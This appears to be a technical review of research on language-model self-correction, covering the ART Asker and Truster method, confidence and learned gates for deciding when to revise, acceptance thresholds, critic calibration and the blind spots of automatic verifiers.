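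A better judge revises less and gains more. To test this, the researchers built Askers from MetaMath, a set of Llama models with extra training on more than 250,000 mathematics examples. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of drafts revised gives the net number of answers that each Asker gained per 100 revisions, always starting from LLaMA 70B's drafts at 59.74%:

| Asker | Drafts revised | Accuracy after revision | Net gain per 100 revisions |
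|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA 7B** | 48% | 61.33% | 3.3 |
| **MetaMath 7B** | 35% | 62.31% | 7.3 |
| **LLaMA 13B** | 36% | 62.74% | 8.3 |
| **MetaMath 13B** | 27% | 64.06% | 16.0 |

About 40% of the drafts were wrong, so an Asker that sent only 27% for revision must have missed at least about a third of the errors. It still did best, because it wasted fewer revisions on correct answers or on problems that LLaMA couldn't solve.

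The Asker doesn't need to be good at solving the problems. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on GSM8K, solved 50.0% of the test problems. An Asker of that size, trained on LLaMA 70B's mistakes, improved the answers of GPT-4, which solved 92%. Revision reduced the number of errors by 7% for LLaMA, 20% for ChatGPT and 23% for GPT-4. The stronger models gained proportionally more, presumably because they make better use of a second attempt.

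### Results on questions of fact

StrategyQA, the set of yes/no questions with unstated reasoning steps, went less well. The test set had 458 questions:

| Accuracy (%) | LLaMA 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft** | 74.45 | 73.58 |
| **Own revision** | 75.15 | 70.52 |
| **Own revision and own choice** | 75.74 | 74.89 |
| **7B Asker** | 76.22 | 73.84 |
| **7B Asker and Truster** | 76.12 | 74.04 |
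| **13B Asker** | 78.38 | 75.76 |
| **13B Asker and Truster** | 78.44 | 75.86 |

The Truster changed accuracy by between −0.10 and +0.20 points, which is less than the 0.22 points a single question is worth. Shridhar and colleagues explain that it is hard to rank two factual claims without knowing the facts. If a 13B model has never learned when koalas became known in Europe, training it on more pairs won't enable it to identify which of two accounts of Alexander Hamilton's knowledge of koalas is right.

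ChatGPT was better at choosing here. Its revisions lowered accuracy by 3 points, but choosing between draft and revision raised accuracy to 74.89%, higher than that of the drafts alone. The full pipeline reached only 74.04% with the 7B Asker, but with the 13B Asker it beat ChatGPT's choices by 1 point, or about four questions. The 5-point gain that the paper reports for ChatGPT on this task compares the 13B Asker with ChatGPT's revisions before ChatGPT could reject any.

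The researchers also put the facts needed for each question, which StrategyQA supplies, into the revision prompt but not the draft prompt. For "Can a greyhound walk on two legs?" the facts are that greyhounds are dogs and that dogs walk on four legs, which practically gives the expected answer, no. The paper doesn't state whether the self-revision baseline received the facts too. This matters because in SCREWS, ChatGPT's revisions lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 74.5% without the facts and raised it to 79.0% with them. When Shridhar and colleagues put the facts into the first prompt instead, accuracy went above 90%. On this task, then, a system that could look up the facts would do better to use them for the draft, unless looking them up takes so many resources that it can only do so for doubtful cases.

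### Does the Asker need its questions?

In one experiment, the researchers trained the Asker to answer only "Yes" or "No", without writing sub-questions first. Askers of every size approved every draft. The researchers connect this with the tendency of language models to prefer their own answers. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the small Askers were judging drafts written by LLaMA 70B.

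A simpler possible explanation is that LLaMA 70B is right more often than it is wrong, so a classifier that has learned nothing useful does best by always saying "No". Even a classifier that has learned something may give "Yes" a probability below 50% for every draft, and the system picks the more probable word. Its probabilities could still rank the drafts well, in which case a lower threshold would have made it work. The SCREWS team had noted that a gate's threshold need not be 50% and that tuning it could offset a bias towards one of the words. So the experiment shows that sub-questions made this gate work at its default threshold, but not that a gate needs them.

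A gate can also work without sub-questions. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) trained a scoring model on right and wrong solutions to estimate the probability that a draft is correct, and used it both to decide when to revise and to rank the results. They also trained some models to rewrite the whole solution and others to revise from the first faulty step, which another trained model located. The two kinds of revision fixed largely different problems. When the scoring model chose among the draft and both revisions, a Llama 2 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 65%, a larger gain than when the scoring model chose the best of three independent samples.

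It also matters whose mistakes the Asker learns from. When a 7B Asker trained on its own answers instead of LLaMA 70B's, it lowered LLaMA 70B's accuracy to 59.21%, which was worse than keeping the drafts. For the 13B Asker, the difference between the two training sets was small (62.39% against 62.74%). The choice of training set made almost no difference when either Asker judged ChatGPT's drafts, and the researchers point out that neither set resembled ChatGPT's answers.

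The researchers also trained 13B and 70B models to handle every step alone, writing the sub-questions, the verdict and the revision in one sequence. Both did worse than models of the same size with ordinary fine-tuning on solutions.

### Is it cheaper than training the large model?

All of this requires problems with known answers, and the same problems could train the large model directly. Kamoi and colleagues call it "unfair fine-tuning" when researchers train the correcting model more heavily than the model that writes the first answer. ART is open to this objection, since the Asker and Truster were trained on thousands of marked answers while LLaMA 70B was given only a few examples in its prompt. In response, Shridhar and colleagues compare their 63.85% with the 63.2% reached by a LLaMA 70B that Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned on GSM8K. The scores are roughly tied, so the case for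 ART depends on it costing less than fine-tuning the large model.

The paper lists the training time as 1 GPU-hour (an hour on one processor of the kind used for AI) for a 7B Asker, 4 for the Truster and 75 for fine-tuning the 70B model. It concludes that fine-tuning takes 10 times as much compute as training the Truster, and 5 times as much as training both small models. But its own figures give 19 and 15 times as much in GPU-hours, and 5 and 3.3 times as much in arithmetic operations. The figures are also for the 7B Asker, with which the system reaches only 61.94%, and it needs the 13B Asker to match the fine-tuned model.

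More importantly, the list seems to leave out much of the compute required. Its figures for the small models are close to those Yuan and colleagues report for training models of the same sizes on GSM8K's 7,473 problems alone, but the Asker trained on another 35,000 examples after that. Collecting these examples also requires running the 70B model. Yuan and colleagues needed about 4,500 GPU-hours to sample 100 answers to each training problem from a 70B model. At that rate, sampling five answers per problem takes about 225 GPU-hours, nearly three times what they needed to fine-tune the 70B model. Faster software would reduce this, but the claim that ART saves training compute is doubtful.

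Ask, Refine, and Trust has other advantages over fine-tuning. The large model keeps its general abilities, which training on one narrow task can weaken, and the same Asker and Truster work with several large models. But the fine-tuned model's 63.2% was a low score even in 2023. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) lists three other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-70B that score 81.6% to 82.3% on GSM8K, and reports 83.5% with its own training method. Better training data improved a 70B model's school arithmetic far more than adding a trained Asker and Truster did.

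### Is it better than voting?

Majority voting needs no labelled answers and no training. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT reached 82.5% by voting over three samples per problem, close to ART's 82.64%, although their version of ChatGPT scored a point lower before voting. With nine samples it reached 88.2%. Voting also came close to ART with GPT-4. In SCREWS, it gave 92.94% with three samples and 93.93% with four, against ART's 94.08%.

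If ART revises a third of the drafts, it needs about 1.3 calls to the large model per problem instead of three or four, plus the runs of the small models. The saving may be smaller than that suggests, because answering through sub-questions can use more tokens (words or pieces of words). In SCREWS, it took ChatGPT about 3,600 tokens, counting the prompt, compared with about 1,100 for a plain solution. A system that handles millions of similar questions could still recover the cost of training. For a few thousand questions, voting is simpler and, with enough samples, more accurate.

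### What has lasted

Newer models have long since replaced the large models in these experiments, and GPT-4 already scored 94% on GSM8K, which left little room for improvement. The exact gains are therefore weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from an Asker. The method also needs marked answers, and ideally sub-questions, for each task. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that a large model could write the sub-questions where none exist, but they didn't test this, and they advise against using the method in real settings such as education.

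The division of labor has lasted better. Researchers still train separate models to judge answers, because an untrained model can correctly reject an answer and then reason its way to accepting it. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which the right count is 48 and the draft says 54. The untrained verifier rejects the draft, but its explanation calculates 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concludes that the draft is correct. The trained verifier also rejects the draft, and it identifies the missing step, a separate treatment of divisibility by 4. A gate could use either verdict, but only the trained verifier's explanation would help the large model revise.

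## Can a system tell in advance which answers to revise?

The Asker learned from labels that recorded only whether a draft's final answer was right. Predicting this helps a gate choose which drafts to revise, but the benefit of revising also depends on whether the model would improve a wrong draft or change a right one on a second attempt.

For a single draft, the formula for one round of revision becomes:

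**expected gain from revising = (1 − p)·r − p·h**

Here p is the probability that the draft is right, r is the probability that revision would fix a wrong draft, and h is the probability that revision would spoil a right one. Suppose two drafts each have a 40% chance of being right. The first may contain an arithmetic slip, with r = 60% and h = 5%, so revising it raises the chance of a right answer by 34 percentage points. The second depends on a fact the model never learned, with r = 5% and h = 30%, so revising it lowers that chance by 9 points. A gate that estimates only p would treat both drafts the same way.

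If r and h were the same for every draft, the best gate would need only p. It would revise whenever p was below the break-even accuracy, r/(r + h), which is about 86.5% for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ. How well a confidence-based gate works therefore depends on how much r and h vary between drafts.

### Revising only when confidence is low

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early argument, in *Confidence Matters*, for using a model's confidence to decide which answers to revise. They had GPT-3.5 answer 100 GSM8K problems several times each and counted it as confident on the 87 where its answers agreed. Then they told the model that its answer had problems and asked it to find and fix them. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the confident problems and rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the other 13. Revising everything lowered overall accuracy from 75.6% to 72.4%, while revising only the 13 raised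 it to 77.1%. Thirteen problems is a very small sample, though, and the rule needs several answers to each problem, which a system could also use to take a vote.

To avoid the repeated runs, Li and colleagues wrote an "If-or-Else" prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and to update it otherwise. GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on five benchmarks before revision, 86.6% with this prompt and 82.5% with a prompt that asked it to find problems. For Mistral-Medium, the three figures were 74.8%, 75.2% and 57.7%. The If-or-Else prompt did much better than the critical one, but for Mistral-Medium it hardly improved on the original answers.

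It isn't clear that confidence explains this. In the prompted version, the researchers counted the model as confident whenever it kept its answer. That measure can't distinguish a model that consults its confidence from one that changes fewer answers because the prompt allows it to keep them. The model also writes a second response every time, so the prompt doesn't save computation as a gate would.

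In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence, then judged whether each answer was correct and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Stated confidence predicted moderately well whether a first answer was right (AUROC 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But of the 856 wrong first answers that the model changed, only about a third became right, and confidence barely predicted which ones (AUROC 0.524).

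The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, held a little more information. A simple classifier that read them at the line break after the answer predicted successful repairs with an AUROC of 0.614. A similar classifier for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 0.774 on wrong drafts. A gate could use such a classifier only with access to the model's internals. It would probably also need a new classifier for each kind of task, because the patterns that predicted repairs on trivia had almost nothing in common with those that predicted repairs on a test of logical relations between sentences.

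Knowing for certain that an answer is wrong may not help a model much in correcting it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models a four-choice test of mathematical reasoning. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. The researchers then told each model whether its answer was wrong, without giving the right one. Choosing at random among the other three options would have corrected 33.3% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%. Even if a system caught every error by either of those two models, it would need about six revisions for each correction.

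### Predicting what the revision will do

A gate can instead learn from the effects of revision. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 factual questions from memory, and a search system then found five Wikipedia passages for each question. Before any revision, a gate used the question, the draft answer and the passages to decide whether the model should revise. One gate had learned to predict whether the draft was right, and the other had learned to predict whether revision would fix the draft, spoil it or make no difference. To label the second gate's training examples, the researchers had the model revise every draft and graded both versions.

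| Accuracy (%) | Draft | Every answer revised | Gate trained on correctness | Gate trained on effect of revision | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural search** | 47.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 56.7 |
| **Keyword search** | 47.4 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| **Keyword search, re-ranked** | 47.4 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Training a gate on the effect of revision was better each time than training it to predict correctness, but by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. Only the largest difference was statistically significant across three training runs. Predicting correctness gave a good part of the benefit. The better gate still let through 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. A gate that used the model's stated confidence beat revising everything by less than 0.1 points.

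Access to the passages mattered more to the gate's performance than what it had learned to predict. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues retrained the better gate without the passages, its advantage over revising everything fell from 1.1–1.3 points to about 0.2. In one of their examples, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife and the top passage confirmed this, but the passage also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched its answer to her. A gate could not have predicted that switch from the draft alone.

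The quality of the second answer also limits how much a gate can help. In the same study, accuracy was about two points higher when the choice was between the draft and a fresh answer, written from the passages without the draft, than when it was between the draft and its revision.

### Gates for 29 models

Zhang studied gates for self-correction without outside feedback. The study covers 29 models with downloadable weights and three tasks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of statements about correlations logically supports a causal claim. Not every model has results on every task, which leaves 82 model-task combinations, or settings. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause.

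The gate uses only information available once the draft exists, including the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, the margin between "yes" and "no" (or between candidate numbers), the length of the answer, whether the model ran out of space, and whether a program could find a final answer in the text. Separate classifiers learn to predict whether revision will turn a wrong draft right and whether it will turn a right draft wrong. They are standard statistical models, such as logistic regression and collections of decision trees, and take very little computation compared with a language model.

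Zhang compares each gate with two simpler policies, always keeping the draft and always revising. Over N questions, the gate's gains are:

**gain over always keeping = (repairs let through − harms let through) / N**

**gain over always revising = (harms blocked − repairs blocked) / N**

Both comparisons are necessary, as three of the settings show:

| Accuracy (%) | Draft | Every answer revised | Gate |
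|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ** | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K** | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| **Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause** | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, revising every answer lost a net 278 correct answers, while using the gate gained a net 170. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected wrong drafts and 106 that spoiled right ones. Revising everything includes those same 276 corrections, so it must have spoiled at least 554 right drafts. The gate prevented at least 448 of these errors.

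With Llama-3.1-8B, the gated answers were 26 points more accurate than the drafts, but nearly all of that gain came from revision. The gate blocked 20 of 44 harms but also 12 of 381 repairs, so it added eight right answers, or 0.6 points. The draft accuracy of 17.4% is also suspiciously low, since the older LLaMA 70B scored almost 60% on the same problems in the ART experiments. The set-up is probably responsible. Zhang recovered the settings of one GSM8K run, for a different model, which limited answers to 256 tokens and omitted the model's usual chat format from the prompt. Some of Llama's "repairs" may be answers it finished or stated properly only on the second attempt.

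With the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B, accuracy was the same as for the drafts and 27.6 points lower than when every answer was revised. Revision helped so much in this setting that the best policy was to have no gate.

In settings with a working gate, gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 on BoolQ, but only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Four of the five wins on GSM8K were by a single problem. Part of the reason gates do better on BoolQ may be that changing a wrong yes/no answer always corrects it, so the main task is spotting errors. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Corr2Cause questions also have yes/no answers.

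Gains over the drafts were mostly small, with a median of 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. A plain confidence threshold had a median gain of 0.4 points on BoolQ, nearly as much as the full gate, although Zhang tested it in fewer settings. On BoolQ, the saving in computation may matter more than the gain in accuracy. The policies chosen there avoided a median of 56.5% of the tokens needed to revise every answer.

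A developer could decide separately for each model and task whether to use the gate, always revise or always keep the draft. Across 82 settings, Zhang's selection procedure chose the gate in 50, the policy of always revising in 22 and the policy of always keeping the draft in 10. The chosen policy still did worse than the drafts in 10 of the 82 settings.

All these comparisons give repairs and harms equal weight. Zhang also gives a general formula that multiplies harms by a weight λ and subtracts a penalty for the extra computation, but doesn't test it. If spoiling a right answer is three times as bad as leaving a wrong one, the gate's score for Qwen2.5-7B falls from 170 to 276 − 3 × 106 = −42, which is worse than never revising. A stricter threshold might bring the score back above zero, but it would also allow fewer repairs.

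The gate results are less certain than the revision results. Zhang calls them exploratory because the saved records don't show which version of the training code produced each gate, or whether the gate was tested on questions it had not learned from. Some earlier versions of the code chose thresholds using the validation data they were given, which can make a gate look better than it is. Three gates are also recorded as revising every answer, yet their accuracy differs from that of always revising, which is impossible if both figures come from the same run. The counts of repairs and harms above fit the accuracy figures, but nobody has confirmed that they come from the same questions. The evidence that a gate can fail badly or add little is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gain.

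The study also leaves out commercial frontier models and harder recent benchmarks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested no gates, but its counts show how much one could improve accuracy. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. A perfect gate, which would allow only the helpful revisions, would have raised it to 44.7%. Much of that gap may be out of reach, because a model that is close to guessing will sometimes guess right the second time, and a gate can't predict when.

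### How the request is worded

The wording of a request to reconsider affects how many wrong answers a model corrects and how many correct ones it spoils. Zhang tested five wordings on BoolQ with 11 models, using the same drafts for each wording. One was a neutral request to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed the model to keep its answer, one mildly and one strongly, and two pushed it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one the least. Stronger pressure to switch increased the number of spoiled answers more than the number of corrected ones.

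*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found a similar trade-off with Llama3-8B. When the prompt stressed confidence, the model kept more of its right answers but fixed fewer wrong ones, and a prompt that asked for criticism had the opposite effect. Llama also kept more right answers and fixed fewer wrong ones when more of the worked examples in the prompt showed a model keeping its answer.

At the extreme, a cautious instruction can stop nearly all revision. For some of the arithmetic runs, Zhang told the model to act as a verifier and keep its answer unless it could find a concrete contradiction. With OLMo-3-7B, the system kept the draft on 1,301 of 1,319 problems, 432 of them by default. The model had 533 right answers both before and after revision, which could look like stable judgement if only the totals were published.

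Small changes to the prompt's wording also matter. When Li and colleagues added the phrase "find your problems" to their prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.1% to 75.9%. Tao and colleagues had models rate film reviews from 1 to 10, then presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the models to agree or disagree. Errors grew for all five models, by 5% to 29%. When the prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models revised much less often and errors still grew, but by less.

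A prompt can therefore make a model more or less willing to change its answers, but none of these wordings reliably made it better at choosing which ones to change. The results also mean that a gate trained for one request may need new training data if a developer rewrites the request, because r and h change.

### Deciding while the answer is still being written

A gate applied only after a complete draft can't stop an early mistake from affecting the steps after it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to decide while writing the first answer whether to revise what they have written so far. With their method, ProActive Self-Refinement (PASR), the model marks any passage of its reasoning that corrects or improves an earlier part, then continues from the improved version. It can do this several times or not at all.

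The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Format:** +1 if the answer has the required structure, −1 if it doesn't.
- **Accuracy:** a score from 0 to 1, given by another model that compares the answer with a reference.
- **Refinement:** +1 if the answer is clearly more accurate than the average of several ordinary answers to the same question, −1 if it is clearly less accurate, and −0.5 if there is little difference.

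The −0.5 penalty discourages pointless changes. When the researchers rewarded every refinement regardless of its effect, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on ten tasks fell from 61.7 to 56.2, about the same as its score without any of this training.

With the full reward, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 60.9 to 69.1, and its answers used 41.6% fewer tokens. It averaged 65.0 when prompted to criticize and revise finished answers, and 72.8 when the answer key showed which ones were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 55.9 to 61.7 with 8.4% more tokens, but it gained 29 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gained nothing on GSM8K and lost almost 8 points on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. When the researchers only instructed the models to refine as they went, the averages fell to 51.4 for Qwen3-8B and 40.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

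It is less certain that the models learned when to revise. Han and colleagues report that in a random sample of 384 questions, the original model got 267 wrong, and PASR revised and corrected 235 of these while leaving most correct answers nearly unchanged. That would raise accuracy on the sample from 30% to around 90%, which is hard to reconcile with average gains of 6 to 8 points. The main results also don't include a model trained only for accuracy and format, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary reinforcement learning on the questions rather than from well-timed corrections.

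## How does the quality of the trust decision change the final answer?

An acceptance rule chooses between the draft and the revision. This choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. Let q be the probability that, in such a case, the revision is the right one.

Accepting the revision then repairs a wrong draft with probability q and breaks a right one with probability 1 − q. If a repair is worth 1 and a breakage costs λ, accepting pays off when q is greater than λ(1 − q). Solving for q gives the threshold:

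**accept the revision if q > λ / (1 + λ)**

When breakages and repairs matter equally (λ = 1), the threshold is 0.5 and the rule keeps whichever answer is more likely to be right. The threshold rises to 0.75 at λ = 3 and to 0.9 at λ = 9. A high λ makes sense when people already rely on the draft, as with a program in daily use.

A judge that scores each answer separately can also supply q. If a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so q is the revision's probability of being right divided by the sum of both probabilities. Suppose the draft has a 20% chance of being right and the revision has a 50% chance. Then q is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so the system should accept the revision at λ = 1 and keep the draft at λ = 3.

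That choice assumes the system has to return one of the two answers. In this example there is a 30% chance that both are wrong, which q leaves out. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, uses an older result called Chow's rule to decide when to return nothing. Under this rule, the system should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 90%, and both answers in the example fall well below it.

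### The same judge with three thresholds

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 drafts are right, and that revising all of them would repair 100 wrong drafts and break 80 right ones. Keeping every draft gives 700 right answers, accepting every revision gives 720, and a perfect judge would reach 800. An imperfect judge scores each revision, and the system accepts those that score above a threshold:

| | Repairs accepted | Breakages accepted | Right answers | Net value at λ = 3 |
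|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep every draft** | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| **Strict threshold** | 30 | 4 | 726 | +18 |
| **Middle threshold** | 80 | 24 | 756 | +8 |
| **Lax threshold** | 95 | 64 | 731 | −97 |
| **Accept every revision** | 100 | 80 | 720 | −140 |
| **Perfect judge** | 100 | 0 | 800 | +100 |

One judge that ranks the revisions in the same order each time can produce all three imperfect results. Only the threshold changes, and it moves the total by up to 30 answers. A poorly calibrated judge could easily produce the lax result, because if its stated probabilities are too high, a threshold of 0.5 accepts revisions whose true probability is well below that. A developer with marked examples could move the threshold and gain 25 answers without improving the judge. Closing the remaining gap of 44 answers between the middle threshold and a perfect judge requires a judge that better distinguishes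 good revisions from bad ones, because no threshold on this ranking gets much closer.

Calibration alone wouldn't help. If a well-calibrated judge gave all 180 decisive revisions the same 56% chance, the only possible results would be 720 right answers or 700.

Whether to loosen the threshold depends on the revisions that loosening would add. At λ = 3, loosening is worthwhile only if repairs make up at least 75% of the added repairs and breakages. Going from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 50 repairs and 20 breakages, so repairs make up only 71% and the strict threshold is better. This holds even though the middle threshold accepts 80 repairs and 24 breakages in total, of which 77% are repairs. Loosening the threshold again adds 15 repairs and 40 breakages, which makes the result worse even at λ = 1.

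In practice, the exact threshold can matter less than this. The better of the two gates that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained let through 94% to 96% of the repairs. Across nine combinations of search method and training run, the share of drafts revised ranged from 30% to 74%, but the gate's gain over revising every draft stayed between 1.0 and 1.5 points. Many revisions repeat the draft's answer, so accepting or rejecting them doesn't change accuracy.

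### Training a model to choose

To apply such a threshold, a system needs a score for each answer. The score can come from a separate model trained on marked answers, like the Truster or the scoring model that Havrilla and colleagues used in GLoRe. The GLoRe results show how much choosing between answers can contribute.

With a Llama 2 13B model on GSM8K, global refinement (rewriting the whole solution) and local refinement (revising from the first faulty step) each corrected about 28% of the wrong drafts. Between them, they corrected 41%. Yet replacing every draft with its global refinement raised accuracy by at most a point. The corrections alone would have added about 13 points, so global refinement must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong.

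Accuracy rose from 53% to 65% only when the scoring model (an *outcome reward model* in the paper's terms) chose among the draft and both refinements. The repair figures imply that perfect choices among the same three answers would have given an accuracy of about 72%, so the scoring model gained roughly 12 of the 19 points available. The same language model wrote the refinements in both tests, so most of the gain came from choosing when to use them.

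GLoRe used one model to find errors and another to choose the final answer, because the model that was better at judging whole answers was worse at finding faulty steps. That model, the outcome reward model, had learned which problems the Llama model tends to fail. If Llama usually failed at division, the reward model gave any problem involving division a low probability of success, even before the first step. To train a second model to locate errors, the researchers continued each solution eight times from every step and labeled a step as good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. For the 13B model, the second model was 81% accurate on individual steps, compared with 73% for the outcome reward model, but only 80% accurate on final answers, compared with 85%.

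Scoring answers to one type of problem too low does less damage when the system is choosing between a draft and a revision, because both scores drop and their order may stay the same. It would do more harm in a system that compares a score with a fixed cut-off, such as a gate.

A judge can also respond to things unrelated to quality. When Reitich had a model select from the same four candidate answers in different orders, its selections changed, and so did the rates of repair and harm. A developer can easily check for this by swapping the draft and the revision and seeing whether the choice changes.

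### Confidence that is far too high

*A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well critics predict whether their own advice will work. GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program for a competition problem and submits it to Codeforces, a website that runs it on hidden tests. If the program fails, another model, the critic, sees the code and the available details of the failure, writes a hint, and rates from 1 to 5 how likely the next program is to pass. The first model can try again up to three times.

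The results for 200 problems were:

| Critic | Hints that led straight to a pass, GPT-5 | Calibration error, GPT-5 | Hints that led straight to a pass, GPT-4 | Calibration error, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 9.6% | 0.366 | 6.5% | 0.398 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 7.7% | 0.440 | 5.3% | 0.457 |
| **Codestral** | 7.1% | 0.499 | 4.6% | 0.530 |

The researchers calculated the calibration error by grouping hints by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on larger groups. They converted the ratings to probabilities by dividing by 5. This inflates the error, because a rating of 1, which the prompt defined as "very unlikely", counts as a 20% chance and a rating of 5 counts as certainty. A critic that always answered 1 and was right 9.6% of the time would have an error of about 0.10. The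 measured errors are several times that, so the critics were overconfident even allowing for the scale.

Their ratings still contained useful information. At the highest level of confidence, the success rate reached 30% to 58% at most, which is far from certain but several times the average. A developer could replace each rating with its past success rate, which would correct the calibration without changing the ranking.

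The overconfidence didn't reduce the number of problems A-ProS solved, because the system tried every hint and used tests to judge the results. It would have mattered if the system had used the ratings to choose which hints to try. Tabassum and colleagues propose skipping low-confidence hints, but they didn't test this. The cut-off would have to be low. If solving a problem is worth as much as 20 submissions, any hint with more than a 5% chance of working is worth trying, whereas a 50% cut-off would discard nearly all hints, including most that work.

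They also recommend choosing critics with lower calibration error. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error and the most successful hints with both generators, but this doesn't show that calibration made its hints better. A critic could get a low error on these problems just by rating every hint 1.

### Errors that the judge can't see

If a judge scores a wrong answer as highly as the best right ones, any threshold that accepts the right ones also accepts the wrong one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how many wrong answers get past a judge in a cascade, a system that saves money by using a small model first. The judge accepts or rejects the small model's draft without seeing the right answer, and a stronger model answers the questions whose drafts are rejected. The *blind spot* is the share of wrong drafts that the judge accepts.

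Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more convincing. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on GSM8K, the blind spot grew from 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, though the three largest models, with 7 to 32 billion, were too close to rank.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found the same pattern and offers an explanation. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently afterwards, so its solution reads well, while a weak model contradicts itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked all three models' solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. All three found errors more easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model.

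A stronger judge can catch more wrong answers. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a 7B model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 sent 46% of all answers to the stronger model, although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the right answers too. The system then pays for the expensive model on nearly half of the questions. The judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell from this study how many of the errors GPT-4o mini missed would have been caught with a stricter threshold.

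Published error rates for other judges vary just as widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, lists a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and a trained scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Aksu's paper gives a way to compare them, which is to divide the share of right answers a judge accepts by the share of wrong answers it accepts. When the judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by this ratio. The ratio is about 2.5 for the language model and about 30 for the scoring model. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, acceptance by the language model raises that chance to 85%, and acceptance by the scoring model raises it to almost 99%. The scoring model's 2.0% figure may be too low, however, because its test used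 wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting right ones, and these may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

A system that measures its error rate with its own judge can't count the errors the judge misses. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a 7B model on the stronger model's corrections of its rejected answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The error rate among the answers the system returned hardly moved from about 3% according to the judge, but was between 14% and 32% when measured against the answer key. The retraining was making the small model worse, and the judge's figures didn't show it. This was a single training run, so the exact course may not repeat, but the gap is too large to be noise. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore needs a sample of answers marked by something other than the judge.

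A model is even more likely to miss errors when it judges its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting their own wrong answers were 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds of accepting other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. A judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 50% to 79% of its own.

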